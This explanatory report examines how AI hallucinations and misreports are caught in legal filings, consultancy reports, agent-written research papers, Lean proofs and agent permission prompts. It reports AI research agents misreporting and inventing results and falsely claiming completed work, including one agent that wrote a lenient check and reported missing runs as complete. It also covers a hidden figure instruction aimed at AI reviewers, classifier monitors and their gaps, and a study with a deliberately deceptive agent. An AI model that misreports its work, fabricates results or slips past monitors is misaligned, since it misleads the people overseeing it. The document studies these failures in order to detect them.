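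An NCOSE lawyer told the judge that the group's lawyers had not read Bistro's brief, which contained the warning, although they had been asked to review the reply to that brief. Six NCOSE lawyers were on the case, and both the local lawyer and an NCOSE lawyer said that the NCOSE team was supposed to double-check the citations.

The two remaining errors were also difficult to remove without losing the argument. The woman's lawyers cited Marcum and Cross to claim that under Nevada law a contract obtained by threats is void, meaning that it never had legal force, rather than voidable, meaning that it stands until the victim cancels it. Their new local lawyer later admitted to finding no existing Nevada law that supported this claim. The lawyers therefore could not replace the false citations with real ones, and deleting them would have shown that the claim had no support. The judge struck the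 filings, denied the request to reconsider, and ordered NCOSE and the local lawyer's firm to pay Bistro's reasonable legal fees.

A correction can also make an error harder to see. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over advance payment of legal costs, a lawyer filed a brief in January 2026 with invented citations, quotations and legal propositions. Will (2026) addressed the matter in a letter to the lawyers on 1 July. According to *Chancery Addresses AI Hallucinations in Court Filings* (2026), the corrected brief only removed quotation marks and still misstated the law and described cases inaccurately. The lawyer blamed a paralegal's review and insisted that the underlying propositions were accurate.

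The lawyer had removed the quotation marks but kept the false sentence, which made the error harder to prove. A reader can search the decision for quoted words and see that they are missing, but has to study the decision to find out whether a paraphrase is fair. An Oregon court was harsher about a similar repair in Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, where lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law. Vaquill reports that the court called this a cover-up.

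Some lawyers use the same method again after a warning. In a trademark case, Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue, opposing counsel identified 13 fake citations and fictitious quotations attributed to eight real cases. The court ordered the lawyer responsible to explain why it should not impose sanctions. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the lawyer included more false citations in the response to that order and in a new brief.

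### Reports and rulings with no opponent

Unlike a court filing, a consultant's report has no opposing counsel to check its sources. The client usually wants to use the report, other readers may open only the summary, and nobody has a deadline for objecting. Detecting an invented source then depends on whether someone who knows the subject happens to read the references.

In July 2025, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review of its welfare compliance system by the consulting firm Deloitte, which it had agreed to pay 440,000 Australian dollars for the work. In October, the Associated Press reported that the review contained a fabricated quotation from a court judgment and cited academic papers that did not exist. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, had noticed the errors and alerted the media. He first noticed a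 book attributed to a colleague at the university. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside the colleague's field.

Rudge recognised the fabrication from personal knowledge of the supposed author, which very few readers had. Others would have had to search for the book, and they had no particular reason to check that one. The department published a corrected version in early October, about three months after the original, and Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The corrected version disclosed the use of a generative AI system but kept the same recommendations, which may mean that they had never depended on the invented sources.

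The accounting and consulting firm KPMG had a similar embarrassment in June 2026 over a report about AI. *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full* (Hale, 2026) covers the report's hallucinations and a warning from GPTZero, which makes AI-detection software, that false citations were becoming more common. Like an opposing lawyer, such a company has a commercial reason to look for invented sources. But it can choose well-known targets, and may never check a report from a smaller firm.

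Judges' rulings get less scrutiny than briefs but more than consultants' reports. No opposing party checks a ruling before the judge issues it, but the losing side will read it closely afterwards. In July 2025, a federal judge in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a shareholder lawsuit after a lawyer for the company being sued pointed out that it contained nonexistent quotations and misstated case outcomes. *Fake Quotes and Factual Errors* (2025) notes that the lawyer had lost the motion but did not ask the judge to reconsider it. The errors had stood for about three weeks.

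That same month, another federal court issued an order that a law clerk had drafted with help from Perplexity, an AI search tool. In an explanation quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the judge wrote that every draft opinion in that office normally goes through several levels of review, including cite-checking software. This order was posted to the public docket before any of that review took place. As with Sullivan & Cromwell's verification rule, the safeguard existed but nobody applied it, and readers could not tell from the published order that the review had been skipped.

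## Research papers written by AI agents

If an AI agent ran an experiment and wrote the paper, the only evidence for the paper's numbers is in the agent's own files, and readers usually get just the paper. There is no public record to check, as there is for a court citation, which anyone can look up in a law library.

### Fifteen open problems and 135 papers

In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents do original research and kept everything the agents produced. Ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. The resulting fifteen problems were in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science, and an agent could tackle each of them using only code.

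For each problem, the agent received the original paper with its code and data, the scientist's proposal, and a full list of requirements. It ran its own experiments and submitted a paper, its code, and its logs (the records programs write as they run). The agents had internet access and no time limit.

An AI judge, GPT-6 Astra, then compared each paper with the files behind it. To pass the integrity check, a submission had to meet every criterion, such as reporting numbers that came from the logs and including code that did what the paper described. Only 21 of the 135 submissions passed. Among the other 114, the judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 90, numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and claims of work the agent never did in 68. No submission met all the conditions for a successful follow-up.

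GPT-6 Astra, which was also one of the agents, passed the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers. GPT-5.6 Sol passed on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents never passed.

The check is strict because a paper must meet every integrity criterion to pass. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the judge's verdicts and counted 2,376 criteria, or about 18 per submission. An agent with an independent 90 per cent chance of meeting each criterion would pass on about one paper in six. Claude Opus 5.5 met 90 per cent of its criteria, so its low pass rate partly reflects the all-or-nothing rule. The six agents that never passed had more serious problems, since they met only 54 to 67 per cent.

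Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs and found that in 58 of them the agent checked its own work too leniently. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four kinds of mathematical function at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to confirm that every experiment had finished, but the program checked against the incomplete schedule instead of the plan. It reported 41 out of 41 runs complete, although four planned experiments had never started. A reader who asked for proof that the work was finished would have received that count.

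### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined whether the agents were inventing results or misreporting real ones, and the judge's verdicts suggested misreporting. Submissions failed 52 per cent of the criteria on whether the code matched the paper and 38 per cent of those on whether numbers could be traced, but only 1 per cent of those on results typed directly into the code. In typical failures, a paper reported 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, or ten repetitions when the agent had run nine.

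The researchers then labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand, using the agents' files. They excluded 45 that were settings or not really claims, and found support for 158 of the remaining 211. Another 47 appeared in the files only for a different experiment, metric or run, and six did not appear at all. After weighting the sample to represent all the numbers in the papers, they estimated that 81 per cent of unsupported numbers were misattributed, like those 47. Some agents had reported a standard deviation as an average, or credited the new method with a result from the method it was meant to beat.

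An invented example shows why this mistake is hard to find. An agent runs an old and a new method three times each and saves the error from each run, where lower is better.

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.052 | 0.047 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| New | 0.049 | 0.041 | 0.054 | 0.048 |

The agent's paper reports a mean error of 0.041 for the new method, but that is the error from its best run. This makes a 4 per cent improvement look like 18 per cent. Someone who searches the files for 0.041 will find it and may conclude that the paper is right. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried this kind of search on real submissions, between 87 and 95 per cent of the unsupported numbers passed.

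The same weakness casts some doubt on the 81 per cent. The researchers also changed the last digits of some numbers and searched the files for the altered versions, and 88 per cent of these matched something by coincidence. A number that an agent had made up would therefore probably match something too, and it would count as misattributed under the labelling rules. In one paper, the agent reported that its method multiplied a cost by 1.57, but the labellers found 1.57 only as the number of seconds a step had taken. The agent may have copied the figure from the wrong line or invented it.

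Alfaqeeh and colleagues say that only a few of the matches were with unrelated lines like this one. A standard deviation given in place of an average is less likely to be a coincidence, so misattribution was probably still the more common error, but its true share may be below four in five. The six missing numbers weren't necessarily fabrications either, because an agent could have calculated them without saving the result or taken them from earlier research.

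The estimate also leaves out whole numbers, such as the claim of ten repetitions when there were really nine, and statements without numbers, such as a description of an experiment the agent never ran. The judge found false claims of completed work in half of all submissions.

### Tracing a number to its source

To detect misattribution, a checker has to find out where a number came from. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that does this without a language model. It takes each decimal, percentage or number in scientific notation from an agent's paper, along with the words around it or, for a number in a table, the row label, column heading and caption. The program then looks for matching values in the agent's result files, allowing for rounding. It ignores the agent's code, notes and drafts, because finding a number there doesn't show that an experiment produced it.

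Next, the program scores how well the label on each matching value fits the words in the paper:

score = shared words ÷ √(distinct words in both × words in the paper)

In the invented example, the words around 0.041 in the paper are "new", "method", "mean" and "error". The file labels the value "new", "run 2" and "error". If "run 2" counts as one word, the two sets share two of five distinct words, so the score is 2 ÷ √(5 × 4), or about 0.45. If the agent had reported the correct mean, 0.048, the label would have been "new", "mean" and "error", and the score would have been 3 ÷ √(4 × 4), or 0.75.

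Both scores are above the program's minimum of 0.12, so it runs one more test. It repeats the scoring with ten decoys, which are nearby values that the paper does not contain. For 0.041, the decoys run from 0.031 to 0.051 in steps of 0.002, skipping 0.041. One of them, 0.049, is the result of the new method's first run and also scores 0.45. The program does not certify 0.041, because a wrong value fits the sentence equally well. It would certify the correct mean, 0.048, because none of the decoys for that value scores above 0.45.

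The decoy test is decisive in this example, but in the real papers the word score was the most effective at separating misattributed numbers from supported ones. One agent reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in its files. The best match was a configuration setting with a word score of 0.11, just below the minimum. The decoy test mainly protects against coincidental matches. It cut the share of deliberately wrong numbers that the program certified from 18.9 to 1.3 per cent.

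The program certified 85 of the 211 labelled claims, and the labellers found support for 78 of those, a precision of 92 per cent. The researchers fixed the certification rules before labelling anything, so they could not have tuned them to fit the labels. But the sample deliberately included extra certified numbers, and the program's coverage in the papers as a whole was only about 23 per cent.

A number that the program doesn't certify may still be correct. In the final test sample, 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers had support in the files, as did 61 of 95 in the earlier sample. The program sometimes missed this support because a sentence contained several results, so few of its words matched any one of them. In other cases the files held many similar values with similar labels, or the wrong entry, such as a log line or one with a generic label, scored higher than the right one. Alfaqeeh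 and colleagues recommend relying on the numbers the program certifies and having a person check the rest. Even certification shows only that a number in the paper agrees with the agent's records, and the experiment itself may have been badly designed.

### Language models as checkers

The researchers also asked Claude Opus 5.5 to label the numbers, and gave it the labelling guide, the text around each number and the three best matches from the files. In the table below, anything a method did not approve counts as flagged.

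| Method | Unsupported numbers caught | Supported numbers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for the value | 3 of 53 (6%) | 0 of 158 |
| Provenance checker | 46 of 53 (87%) | 80 of 158 (51%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34 of 53 (64%) | about 5% |

The checker would be exhausting to use as an alarm, because its false alarm rate across whole papers would be about 65 per cent. That is higher than in the table because the sample included extra certified numbers. Claude raised few false alarms, but it missed 40 per cent of the misattributions despite having the relevant evidence. All 19 of the unsupported numbers it accepted were misattributed. The two methods work better together. Among 129 numbers that the researchers had not used for tuning, both methods approved 52, and 51 of those had support.

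Integrity verdicts on whole papers also depend on which model gives them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the official instructions and criteria. It passed 12, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six. The two judges disagreed on eight submissions, and Claude was more lenient on seven of them. Each was highly consistent when it graded the same paper again, so random variation does not explain the difference. No human experts were asked to settle the disagreements, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

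The official judge, made by OpenAI, and Claude, made by Anthropic, both rated the OpenAI agents' submissions best, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation for the ranking. Claude was most lenient towards Anthropic's own agents, although the difference between companies was not statistically significant. The benchmark's figure of 21 passes is therefore less reliable than its ranking of the companies, and the ranking in the regrading is based on only 30 papers.

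A judge that tests only a few numbers can also overrate a paper. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, gave Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol similar scores for integrity, but the provenance checker certified 63 per cent of Sol's numbers and only 14 per cent of Claude's. Only two or three of the judge's criteria for each submission involved tracing numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that it checked mainly headline results, which Claude reported correctly, while many of the other numbers were harder to trace. They would need more labelled examples to confirm this. If they are right, a person who spot-checked the main results would also trust the paper too easily.

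### What peer reviewers can notice

The people who labelled the numbers had the agents' files open, with each number highlighted and its most likely sources listed, so their work doesn't measure what an ordinary reader would notice. Labelling was difficult even with this help. When one labeller checked 20 numbers a second time without seeing the earlier answers, three that had first seemed supported appeared to come from the wrong source. A reader who has only the paper may have no way to spot such mistakes, since a reported error of 0.041 doesn't look wrong on its own.

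Peer reviewers, the researchers who assess papers for journals and conferences, have more expertise than most readers but often see little more of the underlying work. The evidence on what they catch in agents' papers is indirect, and some of it comes from papers written by people. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a project in which software recalculated about 250,000 statistical results in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. Reviewers could have found those errors with a calculator and the figures printed in the papers. They are unlikely to do better with errors that show up only in files they never receive.

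Yin's audit showed that journals also let through many invented references, although anyone can check whether a reference exists. In a separate audit of biomedical papers, reported in Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, about one in 277 of those published in the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a paper that did not exist.

An agent's paper can satisfy human reviewers, at least at a workshop, where standards are usually lower than at the main conference. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) reports that a system called AI Scientist-v2 wrote a manuscript that scored above the average acceptance threshold for a workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe another evaluation, in which researchers judged agents' attempts at the researchers' own unpublished projects and rejected both resulting papers. The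 agents had handled the engineering competently but made little scientific progress. The rejections suggest that specialists can recognise weak research, but noticing a false number in research that looks good is a different skill.

*Epistemic Infrastructures* cites an estimate that AI generated 21 per cent of the reviews for one major AI conference. An AI reviewer that receives only the manuscript has the same limitation as a human reviewer. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) warns that such a reviewer could not tell if an agent had fabricated all of its ablation studies, which are experiments that remove one part of a method at a time to see what it contributes. The report recommends giving AI reviewers the code and result files too. The human evaluation in *FARS* (2026), a project on fully automated research, paired expert reviews with an audit of each paper's source files.

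AI reviewers can also be open to manipulation. Retraction Watch describes a published paper in which a figure contained an instruction to give the paper a good review, hidden in tiny type that matched the colour of the graph. The publisher later retracted the paper.

### Proofs that software can check

Unlike an experimental result, a mathematical proof should have all its evidence on the page. A reader can therefore find a mistake without log files, but may need a lot of skill and patience. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* describes models that cited a published result as if it were stronger than it was, or made a crucial mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Mathematicians encountered such errors in the first round of First Proof, a test of AI models on research problems.

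Software can do much of this work. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and the computer checks that each step follows from the earlier ones. If a step is wrong, the code doesn't compile, however confidently the author describes the proof.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average computing effort was equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.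 About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, and OpenAI promised more.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them because of a sign error (a plus in place of a minus, or the reverse). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). None of the three had Lean code. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, some to repair a proof or correct a statement. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he expected people to find more errors. The three withdrawals in the first day therefore shouldn't be taken as an error rate for the 722 manuscripts.

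People still have to check that the theorem in the Lean code is the theorem in the paper. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post, gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This looks right but is false, because natural numbers in Lean include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Someone would soon notice this slip, because Lean would not accept a proof of a false statement. A true statement that is weaker than the one in the paper causes more trouble, because its proof will compile. Xena reports that the code for about 38 of 290 OpenAI results does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main result,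 but a reader who sees that a paper comes with verified code could easily assume that it does. The agents made a similar mistake when they attributed real numbers to the wrong experiments.

Comparing the two statements is usually easy for a mathematician who knows Lean, but it can take a lot of reading. In October 2026, the company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the difficult definitions carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement was correct was that Axiom's system had managed to prove it.

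Someone also has to run the code. When Anthropic asked the same author to look at its Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's own computer could not handle the 13 million lines, so Anthropic had to provide temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The author had no reason to think that OpenAI's code would fail such checks, but in mid-November nobody had yet run them systematically.

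## Approving an agent's actions one at a time

Some agents ask for a person's approval before each action. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Manual mode in Claude Code, its coding agent, does this for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user sees the command itself before deciding whether to approve it.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment on how well this kind of approval works. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the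 text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm.

Testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 per cent of the time. Anthropic gave the same commands to its classifier, a language model that decides whether to block an action. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent, including 800 that testers approved. It allowed six that testers refused. The other numbers in the table were calculated from these by subtraction.

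| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. That is one more dangerous command stopped for every 175 sessions, and a person would have had to answer every prompt in all of those sessions.

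Testers also did worst on the commands that the classifier missed, where a second reviewer would have been most useful. They refused 15 per cent of the commands it blocked but only six of the 116 it allowed (5 per cent). If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed probably looked more harmless to people too.

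Even the figure of 943 may be optimistic, because the testers had no classifier to rely on. People might check a command less closely if they know that software has already screened it, much as the breast-screening readers missed more cancers when the AI system flagged nothing. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI tools, agreed that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't make them safe, but noted that the classifier still let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through.

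Testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people. The group that reached 50 prompts may have included more people who click quickly, which would exaggerate the decline.

### How far to trust the comparison

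Anthropic published these results to justify a product change. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode, the classifier reviews actions in place of the user. The company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions, and its *Running auto mode in production* advertises that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Anthropic also built the classifier, and the test favoured it if the test commands resembled the kinds of action its rules block.

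The classifier did somewhat worse on real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that the classifier missed 17 per cent of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what Anthropic's employees wanted. The rate is imprecise because it rests on about nine misses. Some of the 52 were collected because an employee had refused them, so people do sometimes catch such actions. Anthropic calls the classifier "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

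The testers had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. Developers protecting their own work might refuse far more than 13.6 per cent of dangerous commands, but they would have to refuse more than six times that share to match the classifier.

Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, so the experiment gives a detection rate but no false alarm rate. In ordinary use, people refuse 3 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts refused about 5 per cent of clearly dangerous ones. The two groups differ, but their similar refusal rates suggest that testers used very little judgement when approving commands late in a session.

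Anthropic also used a language model to grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

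### What a 97 per cent approval rate means

Users of Claude Code approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users click through by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the commands are probably safe. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of prompts, and someone who never looked would approve all of them. Most approvals would be correct in either case, so we can't tell from a high approval rate whether a reviewer is careful. The experiment with the dangerous command is therefore more informative.

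The ways people avoid being asked for approval are better evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically allows certain commands. Nearly all of these users had a rule broad enough to allow almost anything, such as any Python script. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

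*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt had not given enough information to judge the action (some reports involved both problems). The paper gives the example of a request to run setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains.

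Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle an agent's requests for approval. Of the 107 who answered, 48 per cent said they read them carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them and 21 per cent said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that using an agent is pointless if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Each request interrupts work the person wants to finish, and approving it is the quickest way to continue.

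In the same survey, 77 per cent said they check more carefully when an agent asks to write, delete or gain extra privileges. Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw, so this extra care may catch less than people think. The survey was self-reported, and Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third of respondents had become less careful.

Security researchers observed the same decline in attention long before coding agents existed. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes a brain-imaging study in which activity in the visual processing centre fell as people repeatedly saw the same security warnings. Attention recovers after a period without warnings and declines more slowly when their appearance changes, but a developer who answers hundreds of identical prompts a day gets no such break or variety.

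### Missing what hardly ever appears

Rarity is another possible cause, since people who search for something rare often miss it even when they are not tired. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, in which people looked for a target in pictures. They missed 7 per cent of targets when 50 per cent of the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that radiologists, airport screeners and drivers show the effect too.

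Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what changes when targets become rare. People became much less willing to report a target, but their ability to tell targets from other things did not reliably change. The standard measure of that ability is:

discrimination = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate)

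Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0, 93 per cent becomes about 1.48 and 7 per cent becomes about −1.48. When half the pictures had a target, Wolfe's searchers detected 93 per cent of the targets. Suppose they also raised false alarms on 7 per cent of the pictures without one. Their discrimination would then have been 1.48 + 1.48, or about 2.95. When targets became rare, their detection rate fell to 70 per cent. If their discrimination had not changed, their false alarm rate would have fallen to about 0.8 per cent. They would have been just as able to recognise a target, but would have needed more evidence before reporting one.

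If the same thing happens with permission prompts, many of the testers who approved a dangerous command could have recognised the danger if asked directly. The 13.6 per cent would then measure how people behave when they expect every command to be safe, rather than how much they know about commands.

People also search less thoroughly when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they examine fewer objects in each picture and decide sooner that nothing is there. Caruso and colleagues found that the reluctance to report a target is stronger when people learn after each picture whether they were right. Developers may get similar feedback when they approve a safe command, because the work carries on, which confirms that they were right to approve it.

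The comparison with picture searches is limited because the developer is shown the dangerous command and doesn't have to find it among other objects. Caruso and colleagues found signs that small studies with large effects were more likely to be published, and fewer than half of the eligible results came with usable data, so the true effect may be smaller than their average.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the effect, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one worked: inserting short bursts of frequent targets and telling people whether they had found them. It also raised the number of false alarms. The equivalent for an agent would be to mix harmless fake dangers into the approval prompts, which would interrupt developers even more.

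### Why people reject plans

Claude Code can present a plan for approval before starting a larger task. Users reject 39 per cent of these plans, so they are willing to say no to the agent in some circumstances, even though the same users approve nearly every command.

Agents show plans less often than commands, usually before the work begins, so reading a plan interrupts people less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of existing systems, finds that plans and previews of file changes carry the most information, while most approval prompts show only a raw command on a single line. Plans also give people more to judge, because most people who asked for a piece of software have an opinion on how it should work, while few have one on a line of shell code.

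The 39 per cent is not a detection rate, because a user may reject a sound plan when they prefer another approach or have thought of an extra requirement. Anthropic doesn't say how many rejected plans contained a mistake, or how many accepted ones did.

Even experts who engage with an agent's choices often follow it. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 professional analysts work through a dataset with a coding agent. For each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. On the analytical decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the agent had no influence. Neither option was wrong, so the trial measured deference and not missed errors. Still, a person who regularly discusses plans with an agent may be less independent than the rejection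 rate suggests.

Plain wording may help people judge individual actions too. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people with no professional software background to supervise a simulated agent through a day of errands. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for. The prompts described each action in everyday language and included any amount or recipient.

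The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the unrequested ones and only about 6 per cent of the necessary ones, spending around eight seconds on each. Their 59.6 per cent is far better than the testers' 13.6 per cent, but their task was easier in several ways. More than a third of the actions needed blocking, supervising was the participants' whole job, and 18 prompts are too few to tire anyone. Some approvals of unrequested actions may also have been deliberate, since 88 per cent of the participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which they may well have found useful.

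Yan's other two groups suggest that fewer prompts don't always lead to better decisions. In one, a language model allowed eight actions by itself and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven unrequested ones. People blocked 53.9 per cent of the unrequested actions, no better than those who saw everything. In the other group, people first wrote rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They received about 11 prompts each but blocked only 40 per cent of the unrequested actions.

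These participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they settled little in advance. When the agent asked, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. Yan added participants to this group after the original random assignment, which weakens the comparison. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often offer only one alternative to repeated approval, an AI reviewer that users can hardly control.

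### A false claim inside a permitted action

A person who understands commands can see a dangerous one in the prompt, but may not be able to see a fabrication. When the agent writing the heat-pump report asks to save its section on growth, the action is harmless and exactly what the manager wanted. Even if the prompt displays the whole section, the manager can't see that 14.2 per cent is invented, because the evidence is in an error message from an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) similarly argues that, for permissions in general, the action may not contain the information needed to judge it.

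The classifier would not help the manager either. In auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March, the agent can edit files in the user's project folder without the classifier checking the edits, because people can review them later. For the actions it does check, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the results that the agent's tools returned. Anthropic acknowledges that if the agent tries to act on "job abc123", a name the user never mentioned, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up. The 89 per cent therefore doesn't measure how many fabrications such a classifier would stop.

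The testers' 13.6 per cent can't be applied directly to fabrications either. Lee and colleagues' judge found false claims of completed work in half of the agents' papers, so fabrications may be much more common than dangerous commands in some kinds of work, and rarity would then matter less. But checking for a fabrication takes more effort than checking a command, and a person who approves a dangerous command without reading it properly is unlikely to open a source to check a sentence that looks fine.

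Approving a plan cannot catch an invented result, because the agent has not produced any results yet. The manager could require the agent to leave a gap wherever a source fails to load, but would still have to check whether it did. Approving each step would at least show the manager the survey's error message, though they might have stopped reading the prompts by then.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63 per cent of developers expressed doubt about whether agents were doing what they claimed. One interviewee steps in when an agent "claims to have done something but doesn't show me the changes", but this works only when the missing evidence is noticeable.

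## Users misled by a compromised agent

An agent can also mislead its user because an outsider has tampered with it. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people notice this. They built a simulated workplace called HAT-Lab (Human-Agent Trust Laboratory), where 303 people did everyday and professional tasks with an agent that was working against them.

### Nine tasks with a hostile agent

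About 87 per cent of participants used AI tools frequently or every day, and 39 per cent had IT or technical jobs. Each person did three of the nine tasks in a session of about 40 minutes. They received a role and a goal, such as choosing the best candidate as a hiring manager, and the introduction encouraged them to concentrate on the task. The researchers didn't tell them beforehand that the study was about deception.

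The agent misled the user in every task. It ranked a job candidate too highly, overstated one taxi firm's fare by ten dollars so that a rival looked cheaper, and answered a research question with invented citations. It also reported a dangerously high depression score for a patient who was not severely depressed.

For each task, participants said whether they had noticed anything "unusual or questionable" in the agent's output. Li and colleagues counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. A stricter measure counted only people who could also describe what was wrong.

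Participants who saw only a general disclaimer at the start perceived the deception just 8.6 per cent of the time. This main result appears to count tasks rather than people, since the 183 people in this group did 549 tasks and noticed something in 47 of them. On a stricter measure, the group's rate was 2.7 per cent. The rate for all 909 tasks, including those done by participants who saw stronger warnings, was 14.1 per cent. Of the 303 participants, 85 noticed something at least once.

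Detection was poor by any of these counts, but the experiment could not measure a false alarm rate because the agent misbehaved in every task.

In a smaller study, *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (Lit, Crowder and colleagues, 2025), 15 people set up a work laptop with help from a security chatbot that gave sound advice on the first three tasks and harmful advice on the last two. Eight people followed all the harmful advice and four followed some of it. They were most suspicious when the advice contradicted what they already knew, for example when the chatbot suggested disabling the screen lock. They mostly accepted advice to run several antivirus programs at once, because the chatbot's reason matched their own beliefs. However, the instructions told them to act on the chatbot's advice, and the remark in the paper's title suggests that at least one person followed advice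 they knew was wrong.

### Six failure modes

Li and colleagues used participants' comments to identify six patterns of thinking, which they call cognitive failure modes.

| Failure mode | What happens | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Task-focused tunnelling | The task takes up all the user's attention | An IT professional was too busy solving problems to notice any risk alerts |
| Partial verification | The user checks a little and trusts the rest | A student checked the first few items and, when they matched, trusted the agent |
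| Utility override | The agent is so useful that the user sets doubts aside | An IT professional had security concerns but valued the saving in manual work |
| Transparency preference | The user takes a warning as a sign of a good system | An expert felt safer after seeing a warning |
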